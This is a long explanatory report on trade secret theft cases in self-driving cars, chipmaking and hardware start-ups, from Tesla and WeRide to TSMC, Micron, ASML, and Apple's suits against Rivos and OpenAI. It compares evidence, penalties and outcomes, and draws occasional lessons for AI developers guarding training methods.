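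In March 2019 Tesla sued Zoox, a self-driving start-up, and four former Tesla employees, accusing them of stealing information about running warehouses and controlling inventory. One of the four had mistakenly emailed a document from his Zoox account to a colleague's old Tesla address. According to Inter Press Service (2020), Tesla recognised it as a lightly modified version of a confidential Tesla document, now with a Zoox logo, and the employee made the same mistake three days later.

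Zoox settled with Tesla in April 2020. It paid Tesla an undisclosed sum, agreed to an audit of its systems and acknowledged that some of its new hires had brought Tesla documents on shipping, receiving and warehouse procedures, according to Electrek (2020). Zoox did not concede Tesla's wider claim that it had known about and supported the employees' conduct.

Tesla had obtained a similar audit three years earlier from Aurora, the self-driving company that Chris Urmson started after leaving Google. Tesla had accused Urmson and his co-founder Anderson, a former Tesla employee, of trying to recruit its engineers, and alleged the theft of "hundreds of gigabytes" of data. Aurora agreed to pay $100,000 and the cost of future audits, with no finding of wrongdoing, according to Brooklyn Law School. An audit is useful to a former employer because it allows the employer to check a competitor's systems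 without first proving theft, although it works best on documents.

### WeRide and the missing emails

WeRide came closer to winning in court than Tesla did, but the court never learned whether its competitor had used its code. WeRide removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. It alleged that he then secretly founded a competitor, AllRide, and recruited WeRide's head of hardware, Kun Huang. Judge Edward Davila, who also sentenced Zhang, described the evidence about Huang in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020).

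AllRide created an email account for Huang about three weeks before he left WeRide. On 24 July 2018, he opened WeRide's source code repository and, a few hours later, logged in to AllRide's office software. A week later, he and WeRide agreed that he would leave because he had been trying to recruit colleagues. He then searched online for "what is employee solicit and consequence penalty". WeRide alleged that on 7 August he copied folders from a shared work laptop to a USB device. He also wiped his other work laptop that day and said he was removing personal files.

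At a recruiting event in October, AllRide showed a promotional video of a car driving without a safety driver, stopping for pedestrians and overtaking a slower vehicle. WeRide's expert thought a company only a few months old could not have developed this technology independently. AllRide replied that it had built on Autoware, a free, open-source driving program. WeRide sued, and in March 2019 Davila ordered AllRide and Huang not to use WeRide's secrets or destroy relevant evidence.

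AllRide kept destroying evidence. Its server deleted all emails older than 90 days, a setting AllRide said it had chosen to save a few hundred dollars a month, and nobody turned it off until June. After WeRide sued, AllRide also deleted email accounts belonging to Jing Wang and his wife, wiped the laptops of two departing employees and started using a messaging app that could automatically delete messages. Huang altered more than a thousand source code files on his AllRide laptop two or three days after the order, just before he had to hand over the laptop.

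The most important losses were probably the weekly reports in which AllRide's engineers named the code files they had worked on. AllRide had let WeRide inspect what it said was the code from the video. But an AllRide engineer had testified that the car measured the speed of the vehicle ahead before deciding to overtake, and WeRide's expert concluded that the code could not do this. The reports might have explained the discrepancy or shown that the code was fake. Davila declined to find that it was fake, but held that no one could resolve the question fairly without the emails.

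In April 2020 he therefore struck out the defendants' answers and entered a default against them, so they could no longer contest the claims. This is one of the harshest penalties a civil court can impose. It suits a trade secret case because a company that had used stolen code would gain by deleting the proof if judges simply accepted the gap in the evidence.

WeRide gained surprisingly little from its victory, at least publicly. Its lawyers asked for $2 million in fees around 1 May, according to Law360's *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al*, and the parties settled a week later. Under the *Stipulated Dismissal of All Claims and Counterclaims Pursuant to FRCP 41(a)(2)* (2020), each side paid its own costs, WeRide gave up further sanctions and the court cancelled its injunctions. No payment appears in the dismissal, although a private agreement may have included one. WeRide had claimed it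 had invested more than $45 million in its code, according to Midpage's *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*.

### Newer cases

Valeo had better evidence that its secrets had reached a competitor's engineering work. Its software engineer Mohammad Moniruzzaman joined the chipmaker Nvidia in 2021, while both companies were supplying parking and driving assistance technology for the same Mercedes-Benz project. Valeo alleged that he had downloaded tens of thousands of files and 6 gigabytes of source code early that year, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia sued for ‘stealing’ trade secrets from German arm of Valeo* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he shared his screen on a video call with Valeo in 2022 and his former colleagues recognised their code. They took a screenshot before he closed the window.

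German authorities convicted Moniruzzaman of trade secret theft. Nvidia put him on leave, then dismissed him and tried to remove his contributions from its code, according to Midpage's *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation*. Valeo sued anyway in November 2023, claiming Nvidia had saved "perhaps hundreds of millions" of dollars in development costs. Nvidia denied benefiting and said it had developed its technology independently, Yang and Wang reported for DIGITIMES Asia.

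In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that Valeo had enough circumstantial evidence to put before a jury. According to Briefly's *Nvidia faces trial over engineer's stolen' code oops moment*, Nvidia had made rapid progress on parking assistance after Moniruzzaman shared Valeo's secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reported that the companies settled in December, a month before the trial date, without disclosing the terms.

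In another recent case, investors in TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, sued several individuals and Hydron, a competing business that one of them, Mo Chen, had formed. They alleged that TuSimple's secrets were flowing to Hydron and to China. In January 2024 a judge temporarily restricted that flow, and the parties later settled for $42.5 million, according to the law firm BLB&G. The court entered its *Final Judgment and Order of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) in July. If the allegations were true, ordinary access controls would do little in a case like this, because the people who run a company can usually overrule its security staff.

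### What the cases have in common

The table separates what someone admitted or a court established from what the former employer or prosecutors only alleged.

| Person or company | Material and route | Admitted or established | Alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple to XPeng | Project files, by AirDrop to his wife's laptop | Theft of one 25-page document; copying of other data | That the other data contained trade secrets | 120 days in prison, February 2024 |
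| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Photographs; full backup to a personal drive | Nothing in court, though prosecutors say he admitted the copying | Theft for a Chinese company | Awaiting trial in February 2024 |
| Weibao Wang, Apple to an unnamed company | Source code and designs, on a home computer and drive | Nothing in court | The theft, and opening files in his new job | Indicted April 2023, after leaving for China |
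| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla to XPeng | Source code, to personal iCloud | Copying | Theft for XPeng's benefit | Token payment, April 2021 |
| Four employees, Tesla to Zoox | Logistics documents | Some new hires had the documents | Zoox's knowledge and support | Undisclosed payment and audit, April 2020 |
| Kun Huang, WeRide to AllRide | Folders, to a USB device | Deliberate destruction of evidence | Theft and use of source code | Default, then settlement, April–May 2020 |
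| Mohammad Moniruzzaman, Valeo to Nvidia | Source code, by download | Theft, by conviction in Germany | Nvidia's use of the code | Undisclosed settlement, December 2025 |

Several of these people copied files within days or weeks of leaving, but had often been planning to leave for longer. Wang had a signed job offer more than four months before Apple heard of his resignation. One count against him, covering the entire source code, is dated August 2016, five months after he joined. However, prosecutors also described the copy they recovered as the version from around his departure. Chen had not resigned. A company that began watching engineers only when they gave notice would have been too late for almost everyone in the table.

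The Apple engineers had authorised access to the databases. Proudfoot describes several controls on who could enter them but none on how much an authorised engineer could download, and Zhang could take in a weekend what he would not normally have opened in a year. Wang's case raises the harder problem of how much code each engineer should be able to access. His job was to improve the labelling of objects, yet he allegedly left with the source code for the whole project, including the software that plans a car's movements. He may have needed some of that code for his work, but it is hard to see why he needed all of it. AI developers face the same problem with the code that contains their training methods.

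The known penalties are far smaller than the values the owners claimed, partly because the owners had a reason to claim large values. Prosecutors also limited their cases to what was easiest to prove. They charged Zhang over a single document out of 40 gigabytes and made do with one spreadsheet in Levandowski's case, so they didn't have to show that every file was a trade secret. Owners who filed civil suits usually settled before any court could put a price on what they had lost.

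Much less is known about what the new employers did with the material. XPeng hired both Zhang and Cao, which looks suspicious, but nobody has shown that it received Apple's or Tesla's files, and it said it had no connection with Zhang's case (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). The Zoox logo on a Tesla document is better evidence of use, though only of warehouse procedures. The evidence against Nvidia is stronger still, because Moniruzzaman had Valeo's code open while working on a competing product, which Valeo learned only because he shared the wrong window.

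## How have chipmaking secrets left Taiwanese, Korean and American companies?

A stolen chipmaking process takes far longer to put to use than software stolen from a car company, which can run on another company's computers the same day. A factory makes an advanced chip in many hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit, pattern, etch and clean thin layers on a silicon wafer. Each step has its own gases, temperatures and timings. Engineers spend years adjusting these settings to raise the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. They record the settings in files, but often only they know the reasons for them and the many things that did not work.

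Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes chips that Nvidia, Apple and others design. It has accused former executives of taking its process knowledge to competitors, and its engineers have let an outsider photograph their screens. Memory makers such as Toshiba and Micron have lost files. Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 28 or 2 nanometres. A lower number means a newer process, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

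### Two executives from TSMC

Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC until February 2009. He then taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung. In July 2011, after his two-year non-compete agreement had expired, he joined Samsung's chip business. TSMC sued him that autumn, relying largely on how Samsung's chips looked under a microscope because it had no stolen hard drive as evidence.

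TSMC's experts compared transistors made by TSMC, Samsung and IBM over several generations. According to a 2015 account in the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth, the differences between Samsung's transistors and TSMC's shrank with each generation from 45 to 28 nanometres. The experts expected the next generation to be so similar that someone examining only a chip's structure might not be able to tell which company made it.

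The comparison is suggestive because Samsung had developed its processes in an alliance with IBM, so its transistors might have been expected to keep resembling IBM's, but they came to resemble TSMC's. The resemblance alone cannot show whether anyone gave Samsung TSMC's secrets, since Samsung could lawfully cut open and study TSMC's chips, and both companies bought machines from the same suppliers. TSMC did not have to rule out these explanations, because it was asking the court to restrain Liang and was not seeking damages from Samsung.

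Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court ruled for TSMC in 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in August 2015. The ruling barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, even though his non-compete agreement had expired long before. It also barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff.

By then the ban had only four months left. Samsung had been mass-producing 14-nanometre chips since early 2015, ahead of TSMC's competing 16-nanometre process, and had won part of the order for that year's iPhone processors. If Liang had taught Samsung's engineers any secrets, no court order could undo that. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which started producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. SMIC may have benefited from TSMC's or Samsung's secrets, or simply from Liang's decades of experience,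 and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

TSMC faced much the same problem when Lo Wei-jen left in 2025. Lee and Blanchard's *Taiwan Raids Home of Executive in TSMC-Intel Dispute* reports that Lo had spent 18 years at Intel before joining TSMC in 2004, and that he helped bring TSMC's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre chips into mass production. According to TSMC's account of his exit interview on 22 July, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC sues former executive over defection to Intel*, the company's general counsel reminded him of his non-compete agreement and asked about his plans, and he replied that he would join an academic institution. He joined Intel in October.

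TSMC sued him the following month. According to Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025), the suit rested on the non-compete agreement, and TSMC said there was a "high probability" that Lo would use its secrets or pass them to Intel. It did not say that it had caught him doing so. TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025) reported that TSMC also alleged he had accessed information on its 2-nanometre process and on A14, a later generation, before he retired. Intel denied the accusations and called movement between companies "a common and healthy part of our industry".

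Access alone is weak evidence against someone as senior as Lo. However, he was in charge of corporate strategy development by the time he retired, according to The Mainstream's *Former TSMC executive investigated over alleged leak of advanced chip technology* (2026). He may have needed detailed process data less in that job than in his earlier ones, so the strength of the evidence could depend a good deal on what he asked to see and when.

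The dispute soon became a criminal investigation as well. Prosecutors searched Lo's homes in Taipei and Hsinchu and took computers, according to ChannelNews' *Ex-TSMC Executive’s Homes Raided Amid Trade Secrets Dispute with Intel*. *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the authorities had started seizing his shares and real estate by July 2026. By then, Taiwan's economics ministry had also suspended an honour that a leading research institute gave him shortly before he joined Intel, according to *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」 工研院榮譽院士資訊全摘除* (陳 and 陶, 2026). The claims against him were still allegations at that point.

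Lo's career also makes it harder to say that know-how belongs to one company. He had 18 years of experience at Intel when TSMC hired him, and TSMC presumably valued him for it.

### From Toshiba's flash data to handwritten DRAM recipes

A copied file gives investigators something more concrete to look for, but they may not look for it until years later. In 2008 Yoshitaka Sugita, an engineer at the American company SanDisk, copied Toshiba's research data on NAND flash memory, which stores photos and apps in phones. Toshiba was SanDisk's partner in a Japanese factory. Sugita then took a job at the South Korean memory maker Hynix, now SK Hynix. Tokyo police did not arrest him until March 2014.

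SK Hynix settled with Toshiba that December for $278 million, roughly a third of what Toshiba had asked for, and in 2015 a Tokyo court sentenced Sugita to five years in prison. Because the companies settled, no court determined how much the data had helped SK Hynix, which was already making flash memory. The six-year delay would have given SK Hynix time to use anything useful in several generations of products. Toshiba's personnel checks could have done little to stop Sugita, because he worked for its partner.

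The clearest evidence of a recipient using stolen files comes from a case involving Micron, an American maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. In 2015 Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan, moved to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. UMC soon agreed to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed Chinese company. Chen recruited engineers from Micron for the project. According to the US Justice Department, one of them, Kenny Wang, had taken more than 900 confidential files.

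UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. According to the facts that accompanied its plea, Wang used Micron's files to adjust UMC's design rules, which set how small the parts of a circuit can be and how close together they can sit. UMC's IT department, which monitored company computers, at one point noticed Micron's material on them. Chen, a senior manager, then approved two laptops that were not on the company network, so that the engineers could go on reading the files without the IT department noticing.

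Fujian Jinhua was supposed to receive the finished technology, but a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, acquitted it in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. Prosecutors had not proved that it had taken part in the theft. The acquittal did little for the company because the US Commerce Department had already restricted exports to it in October 2018, which the department could do without proving theft. The restrictions cut Jinhua off from the American machines it needed, and its plans to produce DRAM stalled within months.

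CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, got much further. South Korean prosecutors have brought several cases over Samsung technology that allegedly reached the company. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing on technology for 18-nanometre DRAM. He had joined CXMT in 2016, when it was just starting out.

In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of DRAM. They alleged that a Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT copied hundreds of process steps by hand, and that former Samsung staff at CXMT then checked the steps and adapted them to CXMT's machines. CXMT began mass-producing this kind of memory in 2023. If the allegations are true, this is the strongest example of a recipient gaining a whole process, although CXMT also spent years and a lot of money on development.

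Copying secrets by hand leaves no download, email or USB record. It would be far too slow for a file of model weights, but a process recipe is short enough to copy into a notebook, and so are some AI training methods.

Taiwanese courts have dealt with smaller thefts of files. A former engineer at Nanya Technology, a memory maker, was sentenced to one year and ten months for copying 20-nanometre technology without permission, according to a law firm's newsletter (TIPLO, 2024). In 2026 Lam Research, an American company that makes chipmaking machines, won a civil suit in Taiwan against an individual. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026) ordered the defendant to destroy the files and pay Lam and its Taiwanese subsidiary a total of NT$3.3 million, a little over $100,000, but rejected the rest of the claim.

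The evidence in Lam's case included engineering drawings of parts for etching and deposition chambers, circuit board designs, test procedures and supplier assessments, according to a confidentiality order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. A competent machine shop can make a part directly from a drawing, without the years of adjustment that a chipmaking process requires.

### Photographs for Tokyo Electron

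In the best-known recent case, secrets left TSMC without anyone needing to download anything. Chen Li-ming worked on improving yields at a TSMC factory before moving to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan. Its Japanese parent, Tokyo Electron, makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and TSMC is its most important customer. Chen wanted TSMC to choose Tokyo Electron's machines for its 2-nanometre process, and he still had friends at TSMC.

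From August 2023, Chen Li-ming asked two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops while he photographed the screens with his phone. A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, didn't have permission to use the database he wanted, so from May 2024 to June 2025 he logged in with passwords borrowed from colleagues who did not know what he was doing. He photographed the data and sent it to Chen Li-ming. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported these details in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

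An employee with a phone camera can copy anything they can display on a screen, which defeats most of the controls that would have stopped Levandowski or Apple's engineers, such as USB blocks, download limits and scans of outgoing email. But someone had to open the files before photographing them, and TSMC kept records of that. It detected "abnormal access" during internal monitoring and complained to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*. By then the photography had been going on for almost two years. Borrowed passwords would have made the access records harder to interpret, because the records pointed to the wrong people.

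The stolen material included data on how etching machines performed in TSMC's 2-nanometre production. Prosecutors alleged that Tokyo Electron reproduced it and used it to review and improve its own etching equipment, according to the Taipei Times (2026) and other Taiwanese outlets. The judge thought Chen Li-ming was mainly trying to "improve his personal work performance", according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*.

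The TSMC leak puzzled people who knew the industry. Mochizuki and Wu (2025) explained in *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* that Tokyo Electron already saw its customers' technology plans for the next ten years, because it needed them to design new machines. The company had little reason to risk that relationship, but an employee trying to win sales had a stronger reason, even if the company stood to lose far more than he could gain for it.

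The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its judgment on 27 April 2026. Prosecutors had added defendants and charges in January, as Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) reported. The table compares the penalties prosecutors sought in their first charges, as given in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), with those the court imposed.

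| Defendant | Part in the case | Penalty sought in the first charges | Penalty imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Collected the photographs at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Used colleagues' passwords at TSMC | Charged only in January 2026 | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files at TSMC | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files at TSMC | 7 years | 2 years |
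| Lu Yi-yin | Deleted photographs at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Charged only in January 2026 | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | NT$120 million | NT$150 million, suspended |

The engineers' sentences depended heavily on how they behaved afterwards. Wu and Ko confessed, and TSMC forgave them in writing. Chen Wei-chieh admitted only the "objective facts", and TSMC did not forgive him. He had also photographed information that the court considered especially sensitive. Chen Li-ming received the longest term because the court convicted him of five separate offences, but it gave him some credit for naming Chen Wei-chieh.

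Reports differ on what the sensitive information was. Bruyas describes it as TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which is newer than the 2-nanometre process. Other reports refer to 14 nanometres, a generation TSMC had been selling for about a decade. The 14-angstrom process is much more plausible, since Bruyas reports that the court called the technology critical to TSMC's future lead. The confusion may come from the law, which uses 14 nanometres as a threshold.

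Tokyo Electron Taiwan could avoid the fine by paying TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million, about $4.8 million in all. The company had settled with TSMC and taken steps to prevent another leak. It had also reported Lu's conduct to the investigators, after Lu learned that someone had recovered the deleted photographs and came forward. However, investigators had found TSMC's secrets still in the company's cloud storage.

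In May the company told Reuters that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Wu and Ko did not appeal either. On 30 July the Supreme Court found no errors in the lower court's work and rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). Lu's appeal was still pending then.

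It is unclear how much Tokyo Electron gained. TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit and the parent company in Japan, and Tokyo Electron says that neither took part in the theft as an organisation. The prosecutors' account implies some engineering benefit. But TSMC, as the customer, could decline to buy the improved machines, a protection it would not have had against rival chipmakers such as Samsung or Intel.

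### Taiwan's law on core technologies

Ten years is much longer than the sentences in the self-driving car cases. Taiwan could impose it because it treats some trade secrets as a matter of national security. It made trade secret theft a crime in 2013 and added tougher offences to its National Security Act in 2022, according to the legal scholar 章 (2026) in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*.

The tougher offences apply to trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which the government lists. Item 19 covers the manufacture of chips "for sub-14nm processes" and the gases, chemicals and equipment it requires. Anyone who steals such a secret for a foreign state, China or a body that one of them controls faces five to twelve years in prison. Anyone who steals one for use outside Taiwan faces three to ten years, no matter who benefits.

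This second offence does not require proof of a link to a foreign government, the requirement that defeated the espionage counts against Linwei Ding. Taiwanese prosecutors can succeed by showing that the secret belongs to a listed technology and that the thief meant it to go abroad, so the offence fits a case where the recipient was a private company from a friendly country.

An employer can also be criminally liable if it did not do its utmost to prevent the offence. Tokyo Electron Taiwan was the first company to be prosecuted and convicted under these provisions. The rule gives a company that hires from its customers a strong reason to ask where a new employee's information comes from, because the company can be liable even if it gave no instructions.

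Taiwan's lawmakers wrote the law with China in mind, but 章 observes that the two cases that attracted the most attention in 2025 involved a Japanese partner of TSMC and an American competitor. The law also doesn't settle which parts of an engineer's knowledge are skill and which are trade secrets.

### New indictments over plans to work in China

In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought their first case over an alleged attempt to transfer core technology to China. They accuse a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, of copying 21 confidential documents about manufacturing processes and materials, according to Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*. They are seeking a seven-year sentence. On 22 July the court ordered him to remain in custody for three months, according to CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026).

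The indictment alleges that between May 2023 and February 2024 Chen and a Chinese national, Ding Xiaohu, planned a company in China that would analyse semiconductor materials. They called the plan the Blue Sea Project and meant to recruit Taiwanese engineers for it. Chen allegedly wanted the documents to impress Chinese investors and technical experts, and took copies home to study. Investigators found the plan while looking into whether Ding was running a spy network in Taiwan. Ding died before they finished.

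Prosecutors say TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every document before anyone could use it in China. If that is accurate, it is the best outcome in any of the chip cases, but TSMC could not recover whatever Chen learned from studying the documents at home.

In August prosecutors in New Taipei charged a former senior engineer at Nanya with secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). In both cases the alleged thief wanted the secrets partly as a credential. Having 21 documents might help an engineer convince a stranger that their experience is real, even if they don't need the documents to do the work.

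### Recipes without engineers

Even a company that owns a chipmaking process has trouble moving it to a new factory. Intel long followed a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory reproduced the machines, settings and procedures of the factory that had developed the process. It copied even details that nobody thought important, because small differences could lower the yield in ways that took months to trace. Intel had all the documents and could send the original engineers to help, whereas a thief usually has only part of the recipe, uses different machines and cannot ask those engineers why a step exists.

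UMC had Micron's files and hired people who knew how to read them, but it still had not brought a finished process into mass production when the American restriction arrived. CXMT allegedly relied on former Samsung staff to make Samsung's steps work on its own equipment. Documents save a team like that time mainly by letting it skip experiments. None of the courts worked out how much time the documents saved, so claims that a theft saved a company years of research usually come from the owner or the prosecutors.

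Tokyo Electron, by contrast, already had the etching machines and the engineers who had designed them. It lacked only information about how such machines performed inside TSMC's factory. Since it did not need to make a 2-nanometre chip itself, a few photographs could be valuable on their own.

A rival AI developer that obtained a training method would probably be closer to Tokyo Electron's position than to Jinhua's, because it would already have researchers, data and computing power, and much of its hardware and basic software would be the same as the victim's. It could test the method in a small training run and learn fairly quickly whether it worked. Some methods depend on fine adjustment at large scale, and a rival using those would still benefit from hiring the people who did the adjusting.

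## How do acquisitions and group hires move secrets between companies?

A company that wants a competitor's know-how can hire its engineers one at a time, hire a whole team, or buy a start-up that the team has founded. These moves are usually legal, and Silicon Valley grew through them. Insurance Journal (2020) recounts how the "traitorous eight" left Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory for a rival in the late 1950s, which eventually led to dozens of new companies, including Intel.

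Ten engineers who leave for the same employer can take much more useful knowledge with them than ten who leave for different employers. An engineer usually knows one part of a system well and the neighbouring parts roughly. Colleagues can fill in each other's gaps, correct each other's memories and recall which approaches failed, so they may be able to rebuild much of the system without taking any documents.

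Companies often buy start-ups to develop a technology faster. When Uber bought Otto, it negotiated payments tied to progress on lidar, which gave Otto's founders a reason to reuse whatever would speed up that work. An acquisition also makes it harder to establish who is responsible. The engineers can deny taking anything important, the start-up can deny knowing about it, and the buyer can say that it acted in good faith. The former employer has to make its case against each of them, and the party with the most money is often the least directly involved in the copying.

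### ASML and XTAL

The Dutch company ASML makes most of the world's lithography machines, which print transistor patterns on silicon wafers. The printed pattern never quite matches the design, so ASML also sells chipmakers optical proximity correction software, which alters the design in advance to compensate. Zongchang Yu, an engineer who left ASML in 2012, founded the start-up XTAL in Silicon Valley in January 2014 and a sister company, Dongfang Jingyuan, in Beijing a month later.

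Yu hired engineers from the ASML division that developed the software. They told their managers that they would be working on unrelated technology, according to a Bloomberg investigation. After one of them, Song Lan, resigned in August 2015, ASML examined his computer. ASML said he had been working for both companies at once and had downloaded ASML files to a hard drive. Another engineer, Wanyu Li, took all 2 million lines of the source code. He became XTAL's IT director and put part of the code on a server that about 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang could open.

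XTAL's lawyer conceded at trial that Li had stolen the code, but said that nobody else at XTAL knew he had it and that the company never used it. This is hard to believe, because the code was on a shared server. Yu had also received emails in which his staff discussed using ASML's code to speed up their work, and he had sent them confidential ASML manuals. Some of the evidence was gone by the trial. ASML said Lan had wiped up to 61 gigabytes after it threatened to sue, and Li admitted breaking his hard drive's circuit board into pieces.

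In January 2016, two years after its founding, XTAL won a $27 million contract with Samsung. ASML said its own software had taken ten years and $100 million to develop, and its lawyer told the jury that XTAL had known in advance which approaches were dead ends. Part of that head start was probably legitimate, since experienced engineers would have worked faster than the engineers who first developed ASML's software, even without files.

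In November 2018 a California jury found that XTAL had misappropriated ASML's trade secrets and induced its employees to breach their contracts. It initially awarded $223 million, based mainly on the research costs XTAL had avoided. ASML could hardly have won much for its own losses. The following April, ASML (2019) said that it had suffered no actual damage "to speak of", because the software brought in less than 1% of its revenue and XTAL's deal with the South Korean customer had fallen through.

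The jury also found that XTAL had acted maliciously, which entitled ASML to punitive damages. The final judgment, in May 2019, came to $845 million. ASML (2019) said it could not collect the money because XTAL was bankrupt, but expected to receive most or all of XTAL's intellectual property instead. An injunction also stopped XTAL from developing the disputed software and barred it from the same field for a time.

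Dongfang was a separate company, and the judge had told ASML to limit its allegations to XTAL. Yu had left for China before the authorities came to arrest him in May 2019. Li received seven months of electronic monitoring and Lan 90 days of community service. Dongfang obtained a Chinese patent in 2019 covering optical proximity correction, among other things. By July 2026 it was trying to raise 2.5 billion yuan (roughly $350 million) on the Shanghai stock exchange, according to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026). ASML's near-total victory shut down XTAL, but XTAL's founder kept a company in the same business.

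ASML's lawyers told the court that the theft was a plot to get technology for the Chinese government, but its management later dismissed this as "wide speculation" and said the engineers had wanted to enrich themselves. Both had an interest in the account they gave, since the lawyers had to persuade a jury and the managers wanted to keep their Chinese customers.

### Apple's suits over Nuvia and Rivos

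Gerard Williams III was chief architect of Apple's iPhone and iPad processors for more than nine years. In 2019 he left to start Nuvia, which designed chips for servers. Apple sued him that August, alleging that he had planned the start-up on company time and spent hours on the phone with colleagues who later joined Nuvia. Insurance Journal reported that Apple did not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or sue Nuvia.

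Apple was left objecting to the planning itself, and California law gives employers little help with that. Williams argued that state law lets employees make some preparations to compete while still employed. In a tentative ruling, Judge Mark Pierce let the case proceed but ruled out punitive damages. He wrote that an employee may not prepare a competing business "on their employer's time and with the employer's resources", though the employer's time is hard to define for engineers who take work calls in the evening.

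Williams filed his own claim, accusing Apple of trying to stop Nuvia from hiring Apple's engineers while recruiting Nuvia's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Drops Suit Against Ex-Chip Exec Williams Who Started Nuvia* (2023). Apple dropped its suit in April 2023 without explanation. According to Engadget's *Apple drops lawsuit against former exec who accused company of spying*, the case had been due to go to trial that year, and Qualcomm had owned Nuvia since 2021.

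Apple had better evidence against Rivos, a start-up that designed systems-on-a-chip, which put a processor and most of a computer's other electronics on one piece of silicon. In 2022, Apple sued Rivos and several of the nearly 50 Apple employees who had left to join it. Apple said at least two of them had taken gigabytes of specifications and design files (MacRumors, *Apple to Settle Trade Secret Lawsuit With SoC Startup Rivos*, 2024).

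Even so, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Apple's trade secret claims against Rivos itself in *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (2023). Edward Davila, the judge in the WeRide case, ruled in August 2023 that Apple had not adequately explained why Rivos was responsible for what its new employees had done, but he allowed Apple to try again. The law firm Proskauer points out that Apple helped Rivos by alleging that Rivos's chief executive had advised the employees not to keep Apple's confidential information.

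Davila let the trade secret claims proceed against the engineers who had transferred files shortly before joining Rivos, but dismissed the claims against two others who merely still had access to Apple's information through synchronised drives. According to Fortune (2023), Rivos argued in a countersuit that Apple was partly to blame for this kind of continued access, because it let employees keep work documents in their iCloud accounts and did not inspect those accounts when the employees left.

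In February 2024, Apple and Rivos reached a settlement under which Rivos would let forensic examiners search its systems and remove any confidential Apple information. The search could remove the files, but nearly 50 engineers still knew how Apple designed its chips.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over consumer devices. The case is the largest dispute so far about an AI company that bought a team to enter a new field, though it does not concern model weights or training methods. According to the law firm Lowenstein, OpenAI paid an estimated $6.5 billion in 2025 for io Products, a hardware start-up that former Apple executives, including the iPhone designer Jony Ive, had founded the year before. The suit also names io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu.

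Tan spent 24 years at Apple, co-founded io and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to Fortune (2026), Apple accuses him of using its confidential code names in recruiting and having people bring Apple hardware parts to interviews. Liu, an electrical engineer, joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that he found he could still open its network storage, told a colleague, Alyssa Peng, that this was "so funny", and downloaded dozens of confidential files. When Peng followed him to OpenAI, he allegedly helped her copy files without alerting Apple's security team, according to Fortune (2026).

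Apple says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. It describes a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", as quoted in JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). In August it said that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple seems to have learned from the Rivos ruling. If Tan ran interviews as Apple alleges, a senior executive was seeking the secrets on OpenAI's behalf. Apple could not point to anything like that at Rivos.

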